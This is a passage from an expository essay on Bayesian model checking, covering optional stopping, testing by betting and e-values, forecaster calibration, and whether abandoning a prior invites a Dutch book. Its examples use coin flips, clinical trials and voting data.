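### Where the split breaks down

The factorisation identifies the fault correctly only if the set has a hypothesis to match every value of the sufficient statistic. Suppose the set says a coin's chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, and a fair coin gives 50 heads in 100 flips. The number of heads is still sufficient and the order of the flips looks normal, so the set passes its test, while the test of the prior gives a tail probability below one in ten million. More flips won't resolve this apparent prior-data conflict, because neither hypothesis is right. Testing each hypothesis separately shows that both fail.

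Whether the set or the prior is at fault also depends on how the set is defined. In the example with a sum of squares of 80, the set was wrong because every hypothesis assumed a standard deviation of 1. If the set allows any standard deviation, the scatter becomes part of the sufficient statistic, and the same 80 can only count against the prior for the standard deviation. Two analysts with the same data could therefore reach different conclusions, each correct for their own model.

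Many models have no small sufficient statistic. For measurements from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the smallest one is the full list of values in order of size, so the remainder is only the order in which they arrived. Evans and Moshonov can still test the set using the gaps between the values, because the probabilities of those gaps don't depend on the centre of the distribution. In complicated models such a quantity may be hard to find, and Evans suggests settling for tests that separate the two faults only approximately, in large samples.

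The boundary is most disputed in hierarchical models. Suppose that pupils' scores vary around their school's average, and the school averages vary around a national one according to a normal distribution. That normal distribution is a prior for each school's average, but it is also a claim about how schools differ. Bayarri and Castellanos, in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, test this level while avoiding a carefully specified prior for the level above it. Evans quotes them as arguing that checks with informative priors can't separate a bad prior from a bad model, and disagrees. If the schools are equally large and the scores equally variable, Evans can split the data again:

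1. The scatter of pupils within schools tests the model for pupils.
2. The pattern of the school averages, given their sum and the sum of their squares, tests the normal distribution of schools.
3. Those two sums test the prior for the national average and for the spread between schools.

Evans counts a failure at the second step as prior-data conflict. Whether more data would fix it depends on which data are added and what they are used for. If one school's average is far from all the others, testing more of its pupils will eventually give a good estimate for that school, whatever the normal distribution implied. But if schools don't follow a normal distribution, adding more pupils or schools won't make that distribution right for predicting the next school.

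## How can a model be tested while the data are still arriving?

The checks for a wrong or badly weighted set of hypotheses start from a complete record of the data. A Bayesian reasoner updates after every observation and could run a check each time, but most of the checks aren't designed for that, because they use tail probabilities that assume the amount of data was fixed beforehand.

### Looking again and again

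Suppose a tester flips a fair coin and rejects fairness if the numbers of heads and tails differ by more than 1.96 times the square root of the number of flips. A single check after a large, fixed number of flips wrongly rejects fairness about 5 per cent of the time. But if the tester checks after every 100 flips and stops at the first rejection, each check is another chance to reject a true hypothesis.

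| Checks | Chance of at least one rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A tester who keeps flipping and checking a fair coin is certain to get a "significant" result eventually. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between heads and tails in n fair flips keeps returning to nearly √(2n ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The tester calls the gap significant when it exceeds 1.96√n. The factor √(2 ln ln n) grows without bound and passes 1.96 at about 920 flips. A stricter test only delays the false result. For a test at one in a million, √(2n ln ln n) passes the limit at a number of flips with about 68,000 digits.

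The term "optional stopping" comes from research on extrasensory perception, the field of Mrs Stewart's card guesses. Shafer (2023) recounts in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* that the mathematician Joseph Greenwood introduced it because Joseph Rhine's laboratory stopped testing each subject once the score looked significant, and then combined the scores.

Extending a study even once can raise its false-positive rate. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe a trial with 50 patients that gives a tail probability of 0.1. This is promising but not conclusive, so the researchers add 30 more patients. Suppose they would do this whenever the first result lies between 0.05 and 0.2, and would then test all 80 patients at the 5 per cent level. If the treatment does nothing, they will announce an effect 6.9 per cent of the time. The error rate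 depends on what they would have done with other results, which they may not know. The tail probability can therefore be invalid even if they add no patients.

The posterior doesn't depend on why somebody stopped, but it can't replace a test of the whole set.

### Betting against a forecaster

The French mathematician Jean Ville described a test that allows repeated looks in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, presents it as a game with a forecaster and a bettor. Each flip is one round:

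1. The forecaster announces a probability p of heads.
2. The bettor buys some number s of tickets. Each costs p and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. A negative s means selling tickets.
3. The coin lands, and the bettor settles up.

If C is the bettor's capital and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ + sₙ × (yₙ − pₙ)

The bettor starts with one unit of imaginary money and may never risk more than the current capital. If the forecasts are right, every bet is fair, so a large final capital counts against the forecaster. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. In a later article, Shafer adds that the players' reputation matters, and that cautious, expert betting over many rounds is more persuasive than a lucky hunch.

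Suppose the forecaster says one half for every flip, but the bettor suspects the coin alternates. From the second flip on, the bettor stakes half the capital on a switch. A switch multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a repeat multiplies it by 0.5. Twenty alternating flips contain 19 switches, so the bettor ends with 1.5^19, or about 2,200, times the starting capital. If one of the 19 had been a repeat, the capital would still have been multiplied by about 740. Staking everything each time would have multiplied it by about 520,000, but a single repeat would have lost it all. If the coin is fair and ten of the 19 are switches, staking half leaves the bettor with 0.11 times the starting capital.

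The bettor must choose each stake before the flip. Someone who notices the alternation only after 20 flips has won nothing yet but can start betting then, and 18 more switches in a row will take them past 1,000.

A bettor who has no particular pattern in mind can divide the starting sum among many strategies chosen beforehand. If a thousand strategies get a thousandth each, and one of them stakes everything on strict alternation starting with heads, 100 flips that follow this pattern turn its share into about 10^27 times the starting sum. Dividing the sum makes this result a thousand times smaller, a reduction like Bonferroni's correction, but the bettor can also look at the result after every flip.

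### Why a correct forecaster is hard to beat

Ville's inequality states that if the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the bettor's capital ever reaches K is at most 1/K:

P( Cₙ ≥ K for some n ) ≤ 1/K

The proof needs only that the bets are fair and that the bettor can't go into debt.

1. Take any permitted strategy, and change it so that the bettor stops betting once the capital reaches K.
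2. Every bet is fair, so the average capital after n flips is still 1.
3. Let q be the probability that the capital has reached K within n flips. In those cases the bettor holds at least K, and in all others at least zero, so the average is at least q × K.
4. Therefore q × K is at most 1, and q is at most 1/K. This is true for every n, so it is true of the endless game.

Step 3 fails if the bettor can borrow without limit, because they could then double the stake after each loss and be sure of coming out ahead eventually.

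A tester who rejects the forecaster when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, even if the game never ends. The tester can check the capital after every flip and doesn't need to decide in advance when to stop.

Ville also proved a converse: if an event has probability 1/K, a bettor has a strategy that multiplies their money by at least K whenever the event happens. When a fixed number of flips settles whether the event happens, the bettor starts with 1 unit and bets so that the capital always equals the event's current probability divided by its original probability. For example, 20 fair flips alternate between heads and tails with probability 2^−19, and the matching strategy is to stake everything on a switch at each flip after the first. So any test that rejects a model when an improbable event named in advance happens (Cournot's principle) can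 be turned into a series of bets.

### E-values

An e-value is the payoff of a unit bet against a hypothesis, where the average payoff is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call the running capital in Ville's game a test martingale. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.)

E-values from successive studies multiply, because the bettor can stake the winnings from one study on the next. If the first 50 patients give an e-value of 4 and the next 30 give 6, the combined e-value is 24. The combined e-value remains valid even if the boss paid for the second group because the first looked promising.

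One divided by an e-value is a valid tail probability, but one divided by a tail probability is not generally a valid e-value. According to Chugg and colleagues, a tail probability has to be converted in a way that usually makes the evidence much weaker. One such conversion turns a tail probability p into an e-value of 1/(2√p). A tail probability of 0.05 then gives an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a tail probability of one in 1,600.

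The bettor who stakes half the capital on a switch acts as if a switch has probability 3/4. The forecaster gives it 1/2, so a switch multiplies the capital by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. After any number of flips, the capital is the probability of the record under the bettor's implied probabilities divided by its probability under the forecaster's. Every e-value is a likelihood ratio of this kind or is no larger than such a ratio, so the likelihoodists are right that a test always involves a rival hypothesis.

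The tester doesn't have to believe in the rival model. Chugg and colleagues give the example of file compression, which can shorten strings from some standard random number generators. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value against fair coin flips. The rival here is a complicated distribution implied by the compression program, and nobody thinks it produced the string.

### One forecaster or a whole set

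A Bayesian who gives equal credence to every bias of a coin makes a single forecast for each flip. After r heads in n flips, their probability of heads on the next flip is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, a bettor who stakes everything on that pattern at the Bayesian's odds multiplies their money by 3.9 million in 20 flips.

But winning against this forecaster doesn't by itself show that the set is wrong. Suppose the coin is fair and the bettor bets as though it were. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the bettor's capital is about 8 after 100 flips, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. The fair coin is in the set, and the bettor profits only because the forecaster's prior also gave weight to many other biases.

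The growth of a bettor's capital helps to distinguish a prior that gives the true hypothesis too little weight from a set of hypotheses that omits it. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a weight of w, the overall prediction assigns any sequence of data at least w times its true probability. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a bettor ever multiplies their money by K is then at most 1/(w × K). Suppose the prior gives a 3/4 chance of heads a weight of one in a million and puts the rest on 1/4, and the truth is 3/4. The capital of someone who bets on 3/4 climbs to nearly a million times the starting stake and then levels off. If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are wrong, and someone who bets on 1/2 can make money without limit.

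To test the set, the bettor has to win against every hypothesis in it. For the two hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4, this takes two games on the same flips, each with its own starting capital. If 100 flips give 50 heads, a bettor who treats the coin as fair multiplies the capital by 1.8 million in both games. The smaller capital is the score against the set. If one of the hypotheses is true, Ville's inequality applies to the capital in the game against it, and the smaller capital can't exceed that amount.

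With every bias in the set, no single series of bets works. Suppose a bet wins a if the next flip is heads and loses b if it is tails. It must not favour the bettor under any bias. For a coin that nearly always lands heads, this means that a can't be positive, and for one that nearly always lands tails, b can't be negative. The bettor can only lose. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove a general version of this result, and get round it by playing a separate game against every bias and taking the lowest capital. The score is

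(probability of the record under the rival) / (its probability under the best-fitting bias)

Statisticians call such a running score an e-process. It is an e-value whenever the tester stops, although it is not the capital of any one bettor. With ten heads in 20 flips, the best-fitting bias is one half, so the half-stake strategy's score of 2,200 counts against every bias. Ramdas and colleagues use a rival that averages over all the ways each flip might depend on the last. After 20 alternating flips, this rival scores about 17,000 against the whole set and about 63,000 against the overall prediction of the Bayesian with the uniform prior.

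The lower score supports a stronger conclusion because it is valid against every bias. It is therefore also valid against every prior over the biases, so no choice of prior weights could explain it.

The test can still miss a pattern. If the coin repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, tails, then flips match the previous one as often as they differ from it, and this rival's score tends to zero. A rival whose predictions depend on the last two flips would detect the pattern. No test can reliably detect some faults, however much data arrive, such as a first flip with a different bias from the rest.

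A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give the data after averaging over their priors. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that it is an e-value against the prior-averaged prediction. It need not be an e-value against each hypothesis included in the average. In the example above, the Bayes factor of 80 in favour of a fair coin is a valid score against the uniform-prior forecaster, but not against a set that includes the fair coin. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that any Bayes factor is an e-value if the hypothesis under test is a single distribution, but that most are not if it is a set, as in most clinical trials.

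Chugg and colleagues compare measures of evidence on 21 criteria from different schools of statistics. Four of them matter most here:

| | Tail probability | Bayes factor with a personal prior | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can count against a hypothesis without a stated rival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits false alarms for a whole set | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps its meaning when the tester stops at will | No | Yes | Yes |
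| Same for every analyst | Partly | No | Partly |

Their main reservation about e-values, reflected in the last row, is that two testers can bet differently on the same data and get different scores. A low score also means little by itself, because a bettor who never bets keeps a capital of 1 however wrong the forecaster is.

### How many flips it takes

If the bettor knows the true chance of heads, the best strategy in the long run is to bet as if it were the rival. The logarithm of the capital then grows on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecaster from the truth at every flip, and no strategy has a faster average growth. The expected wait to reach a capital of K is therefore about

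log₂ K / d

where d is the divergence in bits per flip. If the forecaster says one half and the chance of heads is really 0.6, d is 0.029. A capital of 1,000 is about 10 bits, so it takes about 340 flips.

| True chance of heads | Flips needed for 1,000 to 1 against a fair coin |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 34,500 |
| 0.55 | 1,380 |
| 0.6 | 340 |
| 0.75 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 |

These are averages, and the wait varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 180 flips for the 0.6 coin. After 100 flips with 60 heads, a bettor who knew the bias from the start would have multiplied the money by only 7.5. By the inequality, the chance of this happening with a fair coin could be as high as 13 per cent, so that result is too weak to tell such a small bias from luck with any confidence.

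A real bettor doesn't know the bias, and one who divides the starting sum evenly among all possible biases needs about 460 flips instead of 340. Staking too much is worse. If the forecaster says one half and the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the best stake is 20 per cent of the current capital on heads each time. A bettor who always stakes half loses almost everything in the long run, even though the coin favours heads.

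Freedom to look at any time can also reduce the chance of detecting a real effect by a given sample size. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, notes that a procedure with this freedom can't beat the best test for a sample size fixed in advance. For example, a test planned for 343 flips, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, detects the 0.6 coin about 72 per cent of the time. A bettor who knows the bias and aims to reach 1,000 has done so by then in about 59 per cent of cases, but can keep betting. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a comparison in which tests with looks scheduled in advance detected real effects most often and e-values did moderately worse.

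If a model's fault leaves a pattern in its errors, betting on such patterns can reveal the fault early. Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, studied physical models, including one of a flowing ice stream. Such models are usually checked by whether the gaps between the fitted model and the measurements are about as large as the measurement noise. In three problems, wrong models passed this check but gave materially wrong answers. Kazlauskaite divided the starting sum among 156 strategies, each betting on a particular spatial pattern in the gaps, and raised an alarm when the total reached 20. The total is always at least 1/156 of what the best strategy would have made with the whole sum, so not knowing the pattern in advance lowers the base-2 logarithm of the total by at most 7.3.

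The bets revealed the wrong models after a fraction of the observations, whereas tests for patterns in the complete data needed all of them. But the alarm is evidence against only one fitted version of the model. Other parameters might fit, so an alarm doesn't show that the whole set of hypotheses is wrong.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the days when they put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, it rains on about 30 per cent. The British statistician Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that every coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes along the way is certain of being calibrated in the long run. (This is not the Dawid of the supersymmetry model.)

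The theorem covers much more than days with the same forecast. A tester may choose any days for checking, as long as the choice of each day uses only information available before its outcome. Let pₖ be the share of chosen days up to day k on which the event happened, and πₖ the average forecast for those days. If the number of chosen days grows without limit, the forecaster's own prior gives probability one to

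pₖ − πₖ → 0

The proof treats each outcome minus its forecast as the gain from a fair bet. The total gain or loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of days, so the daily average shrinks to zero.

Choosing carefully which forecasts to check can make the test much more sensitive. The observer who allows every bias for the alternating coin is calibrated on the whole record, since the forecasts approach one half and half of the flips are heads. But if the tester checks only the flips that follow a head, the forecasts are still close to one half and the coin never lands heads. Dawid uses the same selection to show that forecasts that assume independent flips can fail the calibration test when each flip depends on the last. He writes that if calibration fails for a prior that covers the whole set of hypotheses, "the whole model is discredited".

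Calibration also gives a test that doesn't depend on the details of the prior. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and considers the next day's maximum equally likely to be above or below it. Under the forecaster's prior, the results are then like fair coin flips, whatever the prior's assumptions about the weather. If the maximum is above the forecast on 80 days out of 100, the probability of 80 or more such days under that prior was about one in two billion.

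This certainty requires feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, review the case of someone who makes all their forecasts before learning any outcomes. A forecaster who considers the events interchangeable should then expect to be calibrated only if they also consider them independent.

### Judging the forecasts that somebody made

Testing forecasts in this way doesn't require knowing the forecaster's whole prior, so the forecaster could be a person, a weather model or a Bayesian with a prior too complicated to write down. Dawid later developed this idea into the prequential approach, whose name combines "predictive" and "sequential". *Prequential probability*, by Dawid and Vovk, states the approach's weak principle that a test should depend on the forecaster's strategy only through the forecasts the forecaster actually issued. Ville's game meets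 this requirement because the bettor's capital depends only on the stakes, the forecasts and the outcomes.

Ordinary tail probabilities can depend on events that never happened. In a well-known example, which Chugg and colleagues retell, an engineer measures some voltages with a meter that reads only up to 10, and every reading is below 10. A statistician objects that the limit changes the tail probability, but relents on learning that the engineer would have used a second meter for higher voltages. The next day, the engineer discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician asks for a new analysis. The likelihood ratio for these readings is the same whether or not the second meter worked.

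Passing a calibration test is weak evidence that a forecaster is good. Dawid notes that someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is also calibrated. Vovk and Shafer (2005) proved that a forecaster who may randomise can pass any given set of statistical tests, so a forecaster can pass without knowing anything about what produces the data.

Calibrated forecasts can still be bad. Suppose someone always forecasts the share of heads so far. The forecasts approach the coin's true bias, so they are calibrated in the long run. But if the first toss is a head, the forecaster then says that tails are impossible. When the first tail comes, a bettor who put any money on it at the forecaster's odds wins an infinite amount. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) use this forecaster in *Bayes with No Shame* to show that a rule can look consistent by its own standard and still be worse than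 an alternative, whatever the coin's bias. They also prove that optimality by one standard, such as long-run calibration or validity at any stopping time, doesn't imply optimality by another.

Richard von Mises held that a sequence of zeros and ones is random if no rule for choosing when to bet can pick out a subsequence with a different share of ones from the whole sequence. Ville later showed that a gambler who also varies the size and direction of the bets can get rich on some sequences that pass this test. Checking calibration on chosen days is a test of von Mises's kind, so betting can reveal faults that calibration misses.

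### Objections to Dawid's theorem

Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence, as Dawid had suspected. As in Putnam's proof about computable hypotheses, each outcome can be the one that the forecaster considers less likely, which makes low forecasts too low and high forecasts too high. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* extends this result to show that every forecaster fails on typical sequences, in the same topological sense of "typical" as in his argument about periodic strings. The earlier doubts about that topological standard apply here too, and the outcomes of coin tosses usually don't depend on the forecasts. Still, as with Doob's theorem, a forecaster's certainty of being calibrated comes only from the prior.

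The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but not the lesson Dawid drew from it. He saw nothing unreasonable in expecting to be calibrated in the infinitely far future. The theorem assumes a prior that covers all future data and discoveries, including theories nobody has published yet, and no human being could state such a prior. Kadane also asked which finite record should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration, since no finite run of forecasts determines calibration in the limit.

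Dawid proposed in the paper itself that in practice we should look at a long record and an event, chosen in advance, to which the prior gives a probability near zero. He could find no clear logical rule for the details. Betting gives a scale for judging such records, but no threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. Someone who bet throughout at the forecaster's odds, as though the chance were one half, would have multiplied their money by about 6,100. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of ever multiplying it that much was at most about one in 6,100.

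## Is it irrational to abandon a prior instead of updating it?

Dawid thought that a long record of bad forecasts could discredit a whole model. Someone who agrees will eventually want to stop updating and start again with other hypotheses. Bayes' rule doesn't include this step, and according to an old argument, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against anyone who adds it.

### Two bets around a change of mind

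Suppose a bettor thinks that a coin is fair and its flips independent, but would change their mind if the first ten flips strictly alternated. They would then put the chance that each flip differs from the one before at 90 per cent. They accept any bet that looks fair by their current probabilities. A bookmaker who knows all this offers two bets on the eleventh flip:

1. Before the first flip, the bookmaker offers a bet that counts only if the first ten flips alternate. The bettor wins $100 if the eleventh flip repeats the tenth and loses $100 if it differs. To someone who thinks the coin is fair, this is an even bet.
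2. After ten alternating flips, the bookmaker offers $20 if the eleventh flip differs from the tenth, against $180 if it repeats. To someone who now thinks a difference is nine times as probable as a repeat, this is fair too.

| Eleventh flip | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the tenth | −$100 | +$20 | −$80 |
| Repeats the tenth | +$100 | −$180 | −$80 |

The bettor loses $80 if the first ten flips alternate, and nothing otherwise. A third bet makes a loss certain. Before the first flip, the bookmaker sells the bettor a ticket that pays $80 if the first ten flips alternate. The bettor puts the chance of that at 1/512, so they accept a price of about 16 cents. If the flips alternate, the ticket covers the $80 loss, so the bettor ends up about 16 cents poorer in every case.

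Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. It doesn't work against a Bayesian, because their odds on the eleventh flip, given ten alternating flips, are the same before those ten flips as after them. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves the general result and credits its core to David Freedman and Roger Purves (1969). If a person gives every possible sequence a positive probability, a bookmaker can build a Dutch book against them if and only if they sometimes depart from Bayes' rule. These departures also make a person dynamically inconsistent, meaning they sometimes reject a bet after seeing some data, although they would have accepted it beforehand on condition that those data turned up.

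To choose the right side of the first bet, the bookmaker has to know when the bettor will change their mind and in which direction, which most people couldn't say about themselves. Still, the example shows that the bettor's opinions at the two times don't fit together, and the charge of irrationality rests on that mismatch.

### What the inconsistency can cost

Weinstein accepts the charge but asks how serious it is. The alternative is to foresee every pattern that might change one's mind and give each a prior probability, which he compares to making a chess player choose a complete strategy before the first move. He also thinks the formal meaning of "belief" is stricter than the ordinary one. When we say somebody believes the flips are independent, we don't mean that they would still believe it after a hundred alternating flips.

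He therefore starts from what he calls provisional beliefs: for every record that might arise, the probabilities that the person would then hold. Where these don't follow from the previous ones by Bayes' rule, a paradigm shift has occurred. The size of a Dutch book is the loss that the person suffers in their luckiest outcome. Weinstein's main result is that

guaranteed loss ≤ α × L

where α is the probability, under the person's initial beliefs, of ever reaching a paradigm shift, and L is the most that all their bets made after a shift could win or lose together. If somebody shifts only when the model fails a test with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and never risks more than $100 afterwards, no bookmaker can lock in more than $1.

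The proof is short:

1. The person accepted each bet made before any shift at odds that follow from their initial beliefs by Bayes' rule. By those initial beliefs, these bets don't lose money on average.
2. Bets made after a shift matter only if a shift happens. That has probability α, and they then lose at most L, so their average loss is at most α × L.
3. A loss that is certain can't be larger than the average loss.

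For the alternating coin, α is 1/512 and L is $180, so the limit is 35 cents. The bookmaker's three bets took 16 cents. A second version of the result replaces L with the size of the bets that are made before a shift but depend on what happens after it. Here that is the first bet of $100, so the limit is 20 cents.

Every Dutch book needs a bet of that kind. A person who bets only on the next flip and settles up before the one after can change models as often as they like without risking a guaranteed loss. Weinstein shows why by constructing a Bayesian who would make all the same bets. Multiplying the person's forecasts for each next flip, whatever models they came from, along every possible sequence gives a single prior. In the example, this prior gives twenty alternating flips that start with heads a probability of 2^−10 × 0.9^10, or about 0.00034, whereas a fair coin gives them 0.00000095.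 So the equivalent Bayesian gave alternation more weight from the start than a fair coin does. The person never needs to write this prior down, and it is usually much more complicated than the one they began with.

The limit applies only to losses that are certain. Without the ticket, the bettor loses $80 if the flips alternate, as they will on a coin that really alternates, and nothing if they don't. But keeping the old model can cost far more. Suppose someone keeps assuming the coin is fair and will take either side of an even $100 bet on each flip. An opponent who spots the alternation after ten flips wins $9,000 from them over the next ninety. Nobody could have built a Dutch book against this person, because they never broke Bayes' rule.

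### When every record is surprising

The result protects a person only if α is small, where α is the chance of a shift over all possible records, not the probability of the record that caused it. Every run of 100 fair flips has a probability of 2^−100, so someone who changes models whenever a record is that improbable will always change models. Then α is 1 and the limit is the whole stake. Weinstein compares this to testing many hypotheses without correcting for their number. He adds that people may not notice this habit in themselves, because they see only one record in their lives.

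Repeated testing has the same effect more slowly. Someone who tests a fair coin at the 5 per cent level after every 100 flips has a 37 per cent chance of rejecting it within 100 tests, so with $100 at stake the limit rises from $5 to $37. Betting scores avoid this. If a person gives up the model only when a bettor against its forecasts has multiplied their money by 100, then by Ville's inequality α is at most 1 per cent however often the person checks, and the limit stays at $1.

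Both rules assume that the person knows in advance what would count as a failure. Weinstein also covers somebody who thinks of new patterns along the way. Each time they notice a pattern, they write down which future records would make them change models, and work out how probable those records are under the present model, given the data so far. They must keep the sum of these probabilities below α. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and the last six flips have alternated. The person may decide to change models if the next ten alternate as well. That has a probability of 1/1,024, about a tenth of the limit, so they can do this for ten such patterns. Weinstein proves that anyone who follows this rule has an overall α within the limit, and they can check it using only the record they actually saw.

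Under the rule, the six flips that raised the suspicion don't count as evidence, for the same reason that a pattern found in one half of the data needs testing on the other half.

### Keeping other priors in reserve

Weinstein leaves open which model a person should adopt after a shift. The economist Pietro Ortoleva offers a rule for that too in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010; revised version published 2012). He wanted to describe people who follow Bayes' rule for ordinary news but overreact to shocks. In his example, an investor whose economic model gave a financial crisis a tiny probability may decide, when the crisis comes, that the model was wrong from the beginning.

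In the Hypothesis Testing model, a person has a list of possible priors, a "prior over priors" that ranks them by plausibility, and a threshold between 0 and 1.

1. At first, the person uses only the most plausible prior. An ordinary Bayesian would average all of them.
2. When news arrives, they check how probable it was under the prior in use. If its probability was above the threshold, they update by Bayes' rule.
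3. If not, they go back to the whole list, multiply each prior's plausibility by the probability that it gave to the news, and pick the new leader. They then update that one.

Suppose the list holds two priors, "fair coin" at 99 per cent and "alternates, starting with heads" at 1 per cent, and the threshold is one in a thousand. The table shows the probability that the next flip differs from the last while the coin keeps alternating.

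| Alternating flips so far | Ortoleva's person | Bayesian who averages both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 62% |
| 9 | 50% | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% |

After nine flips, the sequence has a probability of 1/512 if the coin is fair, which is still above the threshold. The tenth flip lowers it to 1/1,024, below the threshold, and the person goes from ignoring the alternation to being sure of it. A Bayesian who had both hypotheses in mind reaches the same conclusion earlier and more gradually. Ortoleva thinks people nevertheless use one model at a time, because considering a model takes effort, and because they prefer simple theories and tend to neglect improbable possibilities. He also cites work by Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson, who found that complicated theories can overfit the data and predict worse.

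An ordinary run of ten flips also has a probability of 1/1,024 under "fair coin", so it too sends the person back to the list. This does no harm here, because the run rules out "alternates" and the person chooses "fair coin" again. But suppose the list gives 40 per cent to "fair coin" and divides the other 60 per cent equally among 1,024 hypotheses, each of which predicts a different run of the first ten flips with certainty. "Fair coin" is by far the most probable single hypothesis at the start. After any run, the hypothesis that predicted it leads "fair coin" by 60 to 40, so the person drops "fair coin". Lowering the threshold to one in 1,025 prevents this for ten flips, but not for longer runs if the list has a hypothesis for each of them.

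Ortoleva derives the model from axioms about choice. Bayes' rule follows if, among other things, people are dynamically consistent. He replaces that requirement with a new one, Dynamic Coherence, which restricts circular changes in belief. If a person would become certain of B when told A, certain of C when told B, and certain of A when told C, then their beliefs after A and after C must be the same. Ortoleva proves that anyone who meets this condition and some standard ones behaves as the model describes. If they are also dynamically consistent, the threshold is zero, and the model extends Bayes' rule to events that had probability zero, for which the rule is undefined.

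Weinstein objects that the new axiom rules out almost nothing. If a person gives every possibility some probability, being told A can make them certain of B only if B is true whenever A is. So if A makes them certain of B, B of C, and C of A, then A, B and C must be the same event, and the axiom requires only that a person react to the same news in the same way. Any reaction to any news then fits the model, given a suitable list of priors and a threshold that may be very close to one. The only remaining restriction is that people don't change their minds on hearing something they were already certain of.

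This seems right about the axioms, and Ortoleva himself points out that the model would have no content if ties for the most plausible prior were allowed. But the model does make predictions once the threshold is fixed at a low value, because a person must then follow Bayes' rule after any news more probable than that. A low threshold doesn't keep α low, though, since it may be certain that one of the events less probable than the threshold will happen.

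### Telling a shift from a wrong model

Since one Bayesian can make the same forecasts as somebody who changes models, how would an observer know which of the two they were watching? Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, studies this for people who follow Bayes' rule but may have a wrong idea of how their data arise. If their idea is right, their posteriors must average out to their prior. If it may be wrong, a much weaker condition is enough:

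prior = λ × (average posterior) + (1 − λ) × (some other distribution), for some λ above zero

Suppose a person gives "the coin alternates" a probability of 1 per cent, then sees one of two equally common kinds of record. They raise the probability to 90 per cent after one kind and 50 per cent after the other, an average of 70 per cent. This can be consistent with Bayes' rule, even though they become more convinced whichever kind they see, because λ = 1/70 satisfies the condition. The person could be a Bayesian who expected each kind of record only once in 140 times, and otherwise expected a third kind that would rule out alternation. Their prior is then 0.9/140 + 0.5/140 = 0.01.

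Molavi finds that if the number of possibilities is finite and the prior gives each of them some weight, the condition excludes essentially nothing. It does exclude some changes of belief when a quantity can be arbitrarily large. Someone whose prior has thin tails, like a normal distribution, can't move to posteriors with much heavier tails, because far enough out even a small share of the average posterior would exceed the prior. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who don't know what process generates their information. Their rule for changing beliefs has a Bayesian description as long as learning that the truth lies in some set never lowers the probability of anything inside the set and always lowers the probability of anything outside it.

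So a record of someone's changing beliefs can't usually show whether they dropped a prior or updated a wrong one, but their predictions about the data could. The person above would have to say beforehand that the two kinds of record were very unlikely. Weinstein's bookmaker uses the same information, because the first bet depends on what the bettor expects before the flips.

It also follows that a Bayesian description doesn't show that reasoning is good. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that when the model is wrong, other ways of updating can do better than Bayes' rule. As an extreme case, suppose someone judging a fair coin allows only two probabilities of heads, 1/4 and 3/4. If they start with even odds and ignore the flips, they correctly forecast heads with probability one half every time, whereas updating soon makes their forecasts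 worse by about 0.21 bits per flip.

### Is checking a model part of Bayesian inference?

Statisticians who check their models seldom worry about Dutch books, but they disagree about what checking is. Gelman and Shalizi hold that it lies outside Bayesian inference. They borrow the principal-agent problem from economics, in which someone has to get useful work out of an agent with different aims. Their "Bayesian agent" is an idealised reasoner, now often a piece of software, that starts with a prior and can learn only by Bayes' rule. The principal is the scientist, who doesn't believe that any of the agent's hypotheses is true and has to find out from the data whether the agent's errors matter.

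Gelman and Shalizi's example is a study of how income affects American votes. The first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. A second model let the effect differ between states, and the gap between rich and poor voters was much greater in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi never calculated the probability that either model was true. They see the process as close to Popper's falsification and more loosely like Thomas Kuhn's account of science, with updating as the routine work within a paradigm and checking as the discovery of anomalies.

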